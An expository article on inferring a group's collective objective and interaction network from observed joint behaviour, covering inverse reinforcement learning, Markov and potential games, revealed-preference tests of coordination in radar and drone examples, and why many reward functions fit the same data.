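# Inferring a group's shared objective and interaction network from its joint behaviour

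## The observer's problem and the concepts it needs

Inferring a group's shared objective and interaction network from its behaviour is a problem in machine learning, game theory and network science. The group might be a flock of starlings, the cars at a busy junction, or several hundred software agents working on one task. An observer records the group's joint trajectory, which consists of every member's states and actions at each step, and tries to infer a collective objective and an interaction graph from it. The collective objective is a single function that the group's joint behaviour maximises, whether or not any member represents it. The interaction graph is a network with a node for each member and a link wherever one member affects another.

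A group's shared objective and its interaction network are each hard to infer without the other. Suppose two cars brake within a second of each other. The second driver may have reacted to the first, in which case there is a link between them. Or both may have seen the same red light, in which case they have the same objective (stopping at the line) but no link. An observer who gets the link wrong will probably get the objective wrong too.

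### Agents, games and equilibrium

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. One example from Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey of methods for inferring rewards, in which two cars meet where a ramp joins a freeway, is enough to illustrate the terms.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as the driver on the ramp. The state is whatever about the present bears on the future, here the positions and speeds of both cars. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, make this exact: the state is a minimal set of variables that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes what the system will do, however it got there. An action is one choice at one step (brake, or accelerate). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, possibly with some randomness in it, for instance "brake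 if the gap is under twenty metres". A reward function scores states and actions with numbers, say 1 for each second at cruising speed and −100 for a collision. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. An agent's return is the discounted total,

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

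and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. For a single agent, the states, actions, reward function, discount factor and probabilities of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process.

A Markov game is the same thing with several agents. In the usual definition, given in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), every agent picks an action at each step, the next state depends on the current state and all the actions, and each agent has its own reward function, which may also depend on everyone's actions. The merge becomes a Markov game if the driver already on the freeway can also speed up or slow down.

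An observer usually expects the agents in such a game to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a simplified merge, each driver makes one decision, to go or to wait. A driver gets 2 for going while the other waits, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go. It is an equilibrium for the ramp driver to go and the freeway driver to wait, because the ramp driver would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting and the freeway driver from 1 to −10 by going. The reverse is also an equilibrium, so the same rewards support two quite different patterns of behaviour.

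Lloyd Shapley, who introduced these games as stochastic games, proved that equilibria exist for two players with opposed interests, and Fink extended the proof to any number of players with any mix of interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. Real agents may not reach an equilibrium, however. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that no rule of adjustment meeting a few minimal conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, and they call the concept an incomplete description of what agents do in the long run. An observer who assumes equilibrium could be wrong, since the recorded behaviour may have come from agents who were still learning.

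### Reading one agent's reward from its behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning has two classic forms, and most methods for groups build on one of them.

The older is due to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions make the observed policy optimal. Take a finite number of states and write the unknown reward as a list R, with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π the same table when the agent follows its policy π. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the list of values v satisfies v = R + γP_π v, which gives v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,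 where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal when no action leads, on average, to better states than the policy's own choice does. In symbols, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out why this form is so convenient: once the observer knows the policy and the environment, the conditions on R are linear, and the rewards that pass form a convex region.

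A two-room example shows how much such a condition reveals. At each step an agent can stay or cross over; it always crosses from the left room to the right one, and then stays. With γ = 0.9, the right room has value 10·R_right and the left has R_left + 9·R_right. Staying on the right is optimal if the right room's value is at least as large as the left's, which simplifies to R_right ≥ R_left. The behaviour reveals nothing more about the rewards, so even a reward of zero everywhere passes, and this ambiguity becomes worse in groups. Ng and Russell used linear programming to pick, among the rewards that pass, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this gives 0 for the left room and 1 for the right. The tie-break is sensible, but it reflects the analyst's preference rather than the agent's behaviour.

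There is a further difficulty: real agents make mistakes, and one clumsy turn can be enough to leave nothing but the trivial rewards standing. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by making good behaviour likely instead of compulsory. They describe a path by its features (miles of interstate, number of left turns, and so on), and let its reward be a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over paths match the average features in the record. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing further. When every action has a certain outcome, that distribution has a simple form:

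probability of a path = exp(reward of the path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the observer nudges them until the model's average features match those in the data.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data and a road map of more than 300,000 segments. They gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 trips held back for testing. Its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. Another model, which applied the exponential rule to single actions rather than whole paths, reached 77%, so most of the gain came from learning what drivers care about and only a little from the exact form of the probabilities.

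The single-action form is still more convenient for step-by-step records. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the expected return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The crude version can give equally good routes different probabilities. If one road leads straight to the destination and another forks into two equally good routes, the direct road gets a probability of one half and the other two routes get a quarter each. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version now in common use, which models the agent as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising. The value of every action includes this bonus, so the three routes are equally probable again, and suboptimal actions count as random mistakes.

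### What a second agent changes

The taxi model fits one set of weights to 25 drivers, and Ziebart and colleagues refer to the drivers' collective utility function. But the model's features include road types, speeds and turns, not other vehicles, so it treats each trip as if the driver were alone on the road. That is inadequate for a group that interacts, because each agent's best action depends on what the others are doing.

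Under the rewards above, going is worth 2 to the freeway driver and waiting is worth at most 1, but she waits at the merge because the other car is going. An observer who saw her wait and treated her as a lone agent would wrongly conclude that she likes waiting more than going.

The fix is to judge each agent against the others' actual policies. With those policies held fixed, the other agents are part of agent i's environment, and i faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition probabilities include the others' behaviour. Ng and Russell's condition applies to that process. If it holds for every agent at once, the group is at a Nash equilibrium, so the observer can look for a set of reward functions, one per agent, that satisfies all the conditions together. *MA-UITD* (2026) formulates the observer's task this way, as a Markov game with the reward functions removed and a fixed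 collection of joint trajectories supplied instead. Its stated goal is to find a set of rewards compatible with the behaviour, rather than the one true set.

An observer can learn about a lone agent's reward from its actions by assuming only that the agent is roughly competent. With a group, the observer must also assume a solution concept, the rule that connects rewards to joint behaviour. The group might be in Nash equilibrium, for example, or it might be a team that plays its jointly best plan. The same trajectories can yield different rewards under different solution concepts. *DIML* (2026) describes the whole family of multi-agent methods as inferring rewards under a specific solution concept.

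### A model in which the graph is the objective

A very simple group makes both unknowns visible at once. Put n agents on a line, with agent i at position x_i(t) at time t, and let them all move at the same moment by the rule

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + e · Σ_j w_ij (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

Here e is a small step size, and the weight w_ij, which is zero or positive, sets how strongly j attracts i. A weight of zero means that i ignores j, so the table of weights is the interaction graph. In Markov game terms, the state is the list of positions, an agent's action is its displacement, and the rule is its policy. Engineers call this rule a consensus algorithm. *Distributed averaging for accuracy prediction in networked systems* (2023) describes it as each node replacing its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. That description is correct as long as e times the sum of an agent's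 weights stays below 1.

Now suppose the weights are symmetric, w_ij = w_ji, and define

V(x) = (1/2) · Σ over pairs of w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

with each pair counted once. V measures disagreement: it is zero when all linked agents stand together, and grows as they spread out. To see how V changes when agent i alone moves, differentiate with respect to x_i. Only pairs that include i contribute, and each contributes w_ij (x_i − x_j), so

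∂V/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

This is the sum in the rule of motion with its sign reversed. The rule is therefore a gradient step, x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) − e · ∂V/∂x_i, in which every agent moves in the direction that reduces V, in proportion to how fast V falls that way. The group behaves as if it were maximising −V, although no agent computes V and each responds only to its own neighbours. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) calls V the Laplacian potential and derives the same result in continuous time. If the graph is connected, all the agents end up at the average of their starting positions, as *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) notes for equal weights.

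So the weights describe who attracts whom and are also the coefficients of the function that the group minimises. An observer who recovers them has both the graph and the objective.

For example, three agents stand at 0, 4 and 10, with w_12 = 1, w_23 = 0.5, no link between agents 1 and 3, and e = 0.1. After one step they stand at 0.4, 3.9 and 9.7, and V has fallen from 17 to about 14.5. But a different graph, with w_12 = 0.25, w_13 = 0.3 and no link between agents 2 and 3, produces the same step. The observer can distinguish the two graphs only at the next step, when agent 1 moves 0.35 under the original weights and about 0.37 under the others. The observer has to use the agents' movements before they gather in one place, since every connected graph leads to the same final position.

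The agents' moves can be gradient steps of a shared function V only if their influence on each other is symmetric. If agent 1 follows agent 2 but agent 2 ignores agent 1, no such V exists, because the effect of x_2 on agent 1's move would have to equal the effect of x_1 on agent 2's. *Consensus optimization on manifolds* (2008) explains that an agent descending the gradient must also respond to the agents that respond to it, and therefore restricts the gradient method to graphs in which information flows both ways. With one-way links, there is still a graph to recover but no V.

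### What the observer has to work with

Observers differ in what they can see and do, and the same method can succeed for one and fail for another.

The observer with the least information sees only the agents' states and actions. *MA-UITD* assumes this case and allows no further interaction with the environment after the data are collected. Amin and Singh distinguish seeing an agent's whole policy from seeing only trajectories, which show its choices just in the states it visited. In the averaging model, an observer with a single trajectory knows how the agents moved from the positions they passed through, but must rely on the assumed form of the rule to infer how they would move from any others. The trajectories may also have gaps. Arora and Doshi (2018), in the earlier version of their survey, list inaccurate and incomplete perception among the problems that methods have had to handle.

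Some observers can also read the messages that pass between agents. *Convergence Rate Estimates for Consensus over Random Graphs* (2016) defines the graph by communication, with an edge between any two agents that exchange information. Messages help an observer greatly, but they can be slightly misleading, because an agent can disregard a message it receives, giving it a weight of zero, and can respond to a neighbour that it only sees.

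It matters whether the observer knows the environment's dynamics. Ng and Russell's condition compares what the agent did with what its other actions would have led to, which requires the tables P_a. Ziebart and colleagues had a street map to give them this knowledge. If a steady wind blows every agent on the line to the right, an observer who doesn't know to subtract its effect may attribute the drift to the pull of whichever agent stands furthest right.

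An observer who can intervene is in the best position to infer the network. If the observer pushes agent j one unit to the right, each other agent i moves e · w_ij further at the next step than it would have otherwise. One push therefore reveals every link out of j, in either direction along the line and whether or not the links are symmetric, provided the observer can tell what would have happened without the push. Amin and Singh prove a comparable result for a single agent's reward. If the observer can choose the environment's dynamics freely, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to determine the reward up to its units and zero point, which is the most that behaviour can reveal.

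An observer can also intervene by joining in. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), a learner that knows its own reward plays a Markov game with an expert and infers the expert's reward from their joint trajectories. Taking part gives the learner some control over the situations it observes. It also makes the learner a node in the graph, so the expert's behaviour is partly a response to it.

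## What it means for a group to share an objective

The two drivers at the merge each want to go first, but one goes and the other waits, which is also what a planner controlling both cars would choose. Whether the drivers share an objective depends on how the observer defines a shared objective. It could be a reward common to all members, a weighted sum of their separate rewards, a potential function, or a function that only describes where the group ends up. Evidence that a group has one of these is often not evidence that it has another.

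### Four kinds of collective objective

With a common reward, every agent has the same reward function, so an outcome is equally good for all of them. For example, two robots carrying a table have a common reward if both earn a point for each metre it travels. Agents with a common reward can still choose a poor joint plan. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone receives 0 instead of 1. If an observer sees them choose B and assumes that a team always finds its best joint plan, the observer will wrongly conclude that they prefer B.

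A weighted sum allows the agents to want different things. Agent i has its own reward f_i, and the group behaves as if it were maximising

μ_1 f_1 + μ_2 f_2 + … + μ_n f_n

where the weights μ_i are zero or positive. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, interprets the weights as the members' bargaining power. If every weight is positive, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The converse needs an extra condition. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, explain that under a linear constraint every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum if the rewards are concave, which roughly means that returns never increase. Otherwise it may not. If two agents can have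 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2 each, then "2 each" is efficient, but one of the lopsided outcomes has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights are.

A potential function is about incentives rather than welfare. Write u_i for agent i's reward. A function Φ of everyone's actions is an exact potential if, whenever one agent i alone changes its action,

change in u_i = change in Φ

Krishnamurthy credits potential games to Monderer and Shapley. The merge is a potential game. A driver who goes instead of waiting gains 2 if the other driver waits and loses 11 if the other driver goes. These changes match the changes in a potential Φ that is 0 when both wait, 2 when exactly one goes, and −9 when both go. Φ is highest when exactly one driver goes, and so is the sum of the two rewards (3, compared with 0 when both wait and −20 when both go), so in this case the drivers' incentives are aligned with their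 joint welfare.

Finally, a function may only describe the outcome. In the averaging model, the agents on the line move as if they were maximising −V, but they follow a fixed rule and may have no rewards. Saying that a group acts as if it maximises some function is a very weak claim, since every group maximises the function that equals 1 on its recorded actions and 0 everywhere else. A descriptive function is informative only if it also predicts what the group will do under new conditions.

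### Potential games

Some games have no potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Whoever is losing can always gain 2 by switching. Four such switches lead back to the starting outcome, with total gains of 8, so Φ would have to rise by 8 and yet return to its original value.

Krishnamurthy's equivalent condition for smooth rewards and continuous actions is that the effect of agent q's action on p's marginal reward equals the effect of p's action on q's marginal reward. In the averaging model, V exists only if the same symmetry holds.

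An exact potential game is always a common-reward game in disguise. To see this, subtract the potential from each agent's reward and call the difference d_i. When agent i alone changes its action, u_i and Φ change by the same amount, so d_i does not change. It can therefore depend only on what the others do:

u_i(a) = Φ(a) + d_i(a_−i)

where a stands for everyone's actions and a_−i for everyone's except i's. So agent i's reward is a common reward Φ plus a term that i cannot affect. Conversely, any game of this form has Φ as a potential, because d_i cancels whenever i compares two of its own actions. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) sets out the same equivalence for two players, as an identical-interest game plus a non-strategic one.

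Another way to write a potential game brings in the interaction graph. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes a result of Ui's: a game has a potential exactly when each agent's reward is a sum of terms, one for each subset of agents it belongs to, with every member of a subset receiving the same term. Suppose agent i in the averaging model has the reward −(1/2)·Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)². Then agents i and j share the term −(1/2)·w_ij (x_i − x_j)², and the terms for all the pairs add up to −V. Each link thus represents a small objective that two agents share, and work on network games develops this idea further.

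Agents in a potential game can have opposing interests. Suppose two players each have a button that moves one coin from the other player's pile to their own. The game is zero-sum, but pressing always earns the presser exactly 1, so the number of buttons pressed is an exact potential. The two players therefore behave just like a team that wants as many buttons pressed as possible. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) includes another zero-sum game with a potential, and *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* describes a whole class of games that are strategically equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game.

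### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, the candidates for a collective objective are:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

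Defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so the potential is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. The part of a player's payoff that the player cannot affect is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects.

An observer could record a million one-shot games and still not know whether the players were exploiting each other or were a team that likes mutual defection. Selfish players defect, and so does a team whose common reward is the last column. Whatever a player believes about the other's choice, defecting is better by the same margin in both cases. Mistakes don't help the observer either. If players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), the term they cannot affect multiplies exp(Q) by the same factor for both actions, so it cancels.

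The potential and the weighted sum are also highest at different outcomes. Mutual defection has the highest potential, yet it is the only one of the four outcomes that isn't Pareto-efficient. Mutual cooperation has the highest weighted sum as long as each player has between 40% and 60% of the total weight. Outside that range, the sum is highest when the player with more weight defects and the other cooperates. Averaging the two players' payoffs is a poor way to find the common part of the game, because the average is also highest at mutual cooperation, which neither selfish player would choose. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* gives an example in which this averaging produces a potential game much further from the original than necessary, even though the original has a potential itself.

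Repetition changes the problem. A player who defects today can change what the other does tomorrow, so the term that was out of reach within one round is now partly within reach. Suppose the record shows cooperation in every round. A team that maximises the sum would behave this way, because 6 per round is the most it can get. So would two selfish players who both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. For each of them, constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

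3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, when γ ≥ 0.5

At γ = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. The threat that keeps the selfish players cooperating never appears in the record, because neither player has to carry it out.

If γ is below 0.5, no threat can sustain constant cooperation, since a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the other does. An observer who knew the payoffs and γ could then rule out selfish players from the record alone. Otherwise the observer has to intervene, for instance by forcing player 1 to defect once. In the next round, a team-minded player 2 keeps cooperating, because retaliating would reduce the sum from 6 to 5. A selfish player 2 who follows the punishment rule defects. This test only works if player 2 thinks the defection was deliberate, since a selfish player who knows the observer caused it may not punish it.

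### Testing a group by changing its constraints

An outsider often can't control what any member of a group does, but may be able to change the options available to the group and observe how it responds. Economists call this approach revealed preference. They developed it for single consumers, which is also the easiest case to understand.

In the first week, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one loaf, again for 5. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 4, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second implies that she prefers the second. No utility function in which more is better can explain both choices.

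Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy presents in detail, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Let α_t be the list of prices at observation t, and β_t the list of amounts chosen. The choices are consistent with maximising some increasing utility function exactly when there are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the choice at t, and λ_t is the value of one more unit of budget. If choice s was cheaper than choice t at t's prices, the right-hand side is negative, so u_s must be lower than u_t. For the shopper, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible.

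*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applied a group version of this, which economists had worked out for collective consumption, to a target that tries to detect whether the several radars tracking it are coordinating. The target varies its manoeuvres, and the vector α_t describing its manoeuvre at time t acts as the prices. Radar i responds with a signal β_t^i, and a limit on the network's total power gives the shared budget α_t·(β_t^1 + β_t^2 + …) ≤ 1. The radars count as coordinating if there are utility functions U_i for which their responses are Pareto-efficient within that budget at every time t.

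After several rounds, the target writes down Afriat's inequality for each radar:

u_s^i − u_t^i ≤ λ_t^i α_t·(β_s^i − β_t^i)

The unknown numbers enter linearly, so a linear program can determine whether any values satisfy all the inequalities together. If there are none, no increasing, concave utilities make the responses efficient, and the target concludes that the radars aren't coordinating. If there are some, they supply a utility function for each radar,

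U_i(β) = the smallest, over all t, of u_t^i + λ_t^i α_t·(β − β_t^i)

which the target can use to predict how the radars will respond to a new manoeuvre. It is only one of many that fit.

In practice, the target might measure the radars' total output but only part of what each one contributes. Snow and colleagues therefore also search over ways of dividing the rest among the radars, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer one. In their simulations of three radars over ten manoeuvres, data from an efficient network passed the test. The test wrongly found coordination in 5 of 100 datasets in which every response was random.

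### Allowing for noise

When measurements are noisy, one bad reading can make an efficient group fail the test. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) address this problem in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, using an example in which the radar is now the observer and the group is a set of drones. The α_t describe the radar's tracking signals, and the β_t^i describe the drones' manoeuvres. The drones pursue their own flight objectives while jointly limiting how precisely the radar can locate them on average. This limit replaces the power budget.

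The radar first finds the smallest slack Φ* that makes the inequalities solvable when λ_t^i Φ* is added to each right-hand side. It then simulates the measurement noise ε many times. Each time, it records the largest violation that noise alone could cause, which is the maximum of α_t·(ε_t^i − ε_s^i) over all drones and pairs of observations. Finally, it calculates the fraction of simulations in which this violation exceeds Φ*. If the fraction is above a chosen threshold γ (not the discount factor), the radar classifies the drones as coordinating.

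Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most γ. Their null hypothesis is that the drones are coordinating, so a "false alarm" here means failing to recognise a coordinated group. There is no such limit on the opposite error, detecting coordination among drones that are acting independently.

They tested this detector in simulations with three drones and ten observations. For coordinated drones, the fraction stayed at 1 at every noise level tested. For drones with random responses, it rose with the noise, which made wrong detections more likely, but they don't convert this into an error rate. In further simulations with five observations, they tried a method of estimating the utilities that is designed to limit the worst error. They measured the error as the largest distance between the true set of efficient responses and the estimated one. At a noise variance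 of 1, the method reduced the average error from 6.03 to 5.10 and the worst-case error from 6.53 to 5.72, a fairly modest gain.

### What a passing result is worth

Both studies compared coordinated groups with random ones, and random behaviour is easy to reject. Agents who each optimise independently are harder to rule out, and they pass every time if the observer measures each agent's response exactly. Each group inequality involves only one agent, so nothing connects the numbers for different agents. Shoppers who have never met, each spending her own money sensibly, would satisfy all the inequalities. The radar study's 5% is therefore the rate of mistaking random behaviour for coordination, while the error rate for independent optimisers measured exactly is 100%. Detecting a hidden coalition of drones, companies or AI agents would require a test that independent optimisers fail.

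The test can be made stricter by requiring fixed weights. In Krishnamurthy's definition, the weights can change from one observation to the next, so the group can favour a different member each time. The drone theorem assumes fixed weights, but its inequalities don't enforce them. If the weights are fixed, μ_i λ_t^i must equal the value to the group of one more unit of the shared budget, so all the agents' λs must rise and fall in proportion. Adding this condition would exclude some groups of strangers, because their budgets change for unrelated reasons.

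Another problem is that doubling one agent's utility and halving its weight leaves the behaviour unchanged. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that an observer could estimate the weights to find out who leads the group, but unless the observer has an independent way of comparing the agents' utilities, a large weight may only mean that the observer has measured that agent's utility in large units.

In some situations no dataset can fail the test. Snow and Krishnamurthy point out in their sensor-network tutorial that a single observation always fits, because the observer can put all the weight on one agent and choose a utility to match. Repeated observations under the same constraint always fit too, since the agents might be indifferent among all the choices that exactly use up the budget. If each new budget contains the last one, no contradiction can arise either. The shopper failed because each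 basket was affordable in the other week, which requires budgets that cross. Failure also requires at least two kinds of goods, since with only one the agent just takes as much as it can.

When the observer sees only the group's total response, and the group has at least as many members as there are observations, any data pass the test. The observer can credit each total to a different member and assume that the others did nothing that time, so no member makes two choices that could contradict each other. Measuring part of each member's response, as the target did with the radars, limits how the observer can divide the totals.

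The agents can also interfere with the test. Krishnamurthy shows how a radar can use its own utility function to adjust its responses so that they only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities. This slightly reduces the radar's performance but makes it harder for an observer with noisy measurements to detect that the radar is maximising any utility.

### Efficient groups and groups in equilibrium

A Pareto-efficient outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may be able to gain by changing its own action, though only by making another agent worse off. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is efficient, but either player could gain by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium but is inefficient, since both players would do better if they both cooperated.

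Krishnamurthy also describes a test for equilibrium play. He restricts it to games with a concave potential because, in games of unrestricted form, equilibrium conditions may fit any data. The potential can be of a looser kind, which needs only to rise whenever an agent's own reward does. The data pass if there are numbers φ_t and λ_t^i > 0 such that

φ_s − φ_t ≤ Σ_i λ_t^i α_t·(β_s^i − β_t^i)

The equilibrium test has one number φ_t per observation for the whole group, whereas the efficiency test has a separate u_t^i for each agent. Adding the efficiency inequalities over all the agents, with φ_t equal to the sum of the u_t^i, gives exactly the equilibrium condition. Any data that pass the efficiency test therefore also pass the equilibrium test, so an observer cannot use the two tests to show that a group is efficient rather than in equilibrium.

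The efficiency test assumes that each agent's utility depends only on its own response. Such agents affect one another only through the shared budget, and once they have divided it, each does best for the group by maximizing its own utility. The potential is then the sum of their utilities. Efficiency and equilibrium no longer coincide when one agent's action directly changes another's reward, as defection does.

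Krishnamurthy suggests using the equilibrium test to identify malicious agents that cooperate while moving around a field of sensors. But passing the test would be weak evidence of cooperation, because the two rivals with their buttons also play the equilibrium of a potential game. The agents in his comparison group choose at random, as do those in the comparison groups of the radar and drone studies.

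## Why joint behaviour fits many objectives

To infer rewards from a joint trajectory, an observer relies on four premises:

- the record shows what the agents do in every state that matters;
- the observer knows the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state;
- the observer knows the group's solution concept;
- the observer has the right model of how rational the agents are.

Even when all four premises hold, many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed solution concept. A large set leaves the observer uncertain about the true reward. A false premise is worse, because the set may then exclude the true reward.

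### Ambiguities that perfect data cannot remove

A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Similarly, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that if every payoff is zero, any joint behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

Behaviour also does not determine a reward's zero point or units. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number. Neither changes which policy is best. An agent's random mistakes can reveal the units if the observer knows how randomly it acts. Suppose the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where the temperature λ measures this randomness. If λ is known, doubling the rewards has a visible effect, because the agent chooses higher-value actions more often. If λ is unknown,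 the units remain ambiguous, because doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Shaping is less obvious. Take any function F of the state, and add to the reward at each step

γ·F(next state) − F(current state)

Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −F(starting state), because each step subtracts what the previous step added. The agent's choices can't affect that remaining term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999).

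In the earlier example, the agent crosses from the left room to the right one and then stays, with γ = 0.9. One explanation is a reward of 1 for each step in the right room. If F is 10 in the right room and 0 in the left, shaping turns this into a reward of 9 for entering the right room, −9 for leaving it and 0 for everything else. An agent rewarded for being in the right room therefore behaves exactly like one rewarded for entering it and penalised for leaving.

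In a group, each agent's reward can have its own constant, units and F, so an observer may infer different rewards for agents that actually share the same one.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how large the ambiguity is for a single agent that randomises at a known temperature. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

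r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The observer knows everything on the right except v. With n states and k actions, the observer must find nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state.

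### Gaps in the record and in the dynamics

Suppose a third room opens off the right one, and the agent could go in and stay there but never does. The third room's reward can't be higher than the right room's, or the agent would move, but it could be slightly lower or −1,000. If the door to the third room is locked, the agent's behaviour doesn't set even an upper limit on that room's reward. Unvisited states are a particular problem in groups, because the threat of ending up in them may keep everyone cooperating, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

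The inferred reward depends on the dynamics, P, which appear in its formula. For example, a driver who never takes the shortest road may dislike it, or may know that it is closed. Cao and colleagues note that if an agent randomises and can reach every state from every other, it eventually tries every action in every state, so an observer can estimate P from a long enough record. A record of an agent that always takes its best action doesn't show what its other actions would do.

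For each agent in a group, the dynamics include the other agents' policies, so a mistake about one agent's policy leads to a mistake about another's reward. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) derives an upper limit on this error for two agents that randomise. The limit for agent 1's reward grows with the error in agent 2's estimated policy and is inversely proportional to how often agent 2 plays the action in question, so the reward estimate is least reliable for agent 2's rare actions.

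### Which equilibrium the group is in

Two agents each choose A or B. They each get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. An observer who doesn't know these rewards sees them play (A,A) every time.

An observer who assumes that the team always finds its best joint plan will conclude that A ranks at least as high as B. This is the same mistake as in the earlier game with payoffs of 10 and 1, and further rounds of (A,A) will only reinforce it.

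If the observer assumes Nash equilibrium instead, the record implies two inequalities. Write R_1 and R_2 for the agents' rewards, with agent 1's action first:

R_1(A,A) ≥ R_1(B,A) and R_2(A,A) ≥ R_2(A,B)

Neither inequality includes (B,B), so the observer can't rank it against (A,A). This conclusion is correct but less informative than the team observer's.

If a single agent controlled both choices, its choice of (A,A) would show that (A,A) was at least as good as (B,B), because it could have chosen either. In a group, no agent can move from (A,A) to (B,B) by itself, so (B,B) could be better by any amount even if the agents never play it.

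Seeing the agents also play the other equilibrium, (B,B), wouldn't help either. The observer would learn that R_1(B,B) ≥ R_1(A,B) and R_2(B,B) ≥ R_2(B,A), but neither inequality compares the two equilibria, because a Nash condition only compares outcomes that differ in one agent's action. In a one-shot game, an observer can therefore add to any agent's reward a term that depends only on the other agents' actions without changing the equilibria. Such terms also separate a potential game from a common-reward game.

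Freihaut and Ramponi extend the feasible reward set to Markov games. Suppose the observer knows the game except for its rewards, and sees a Nash equilibrium in which agent i has policy π_i and the others have policies π_−i. A set of reward functions, one per agent, is feasible if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π_i′,

V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s; π_i′, π_−i)

where V_i is agent i's expected return from s. The definition covers every state, so applying it in full requires the observer to know what the agents would do in states they never reach.

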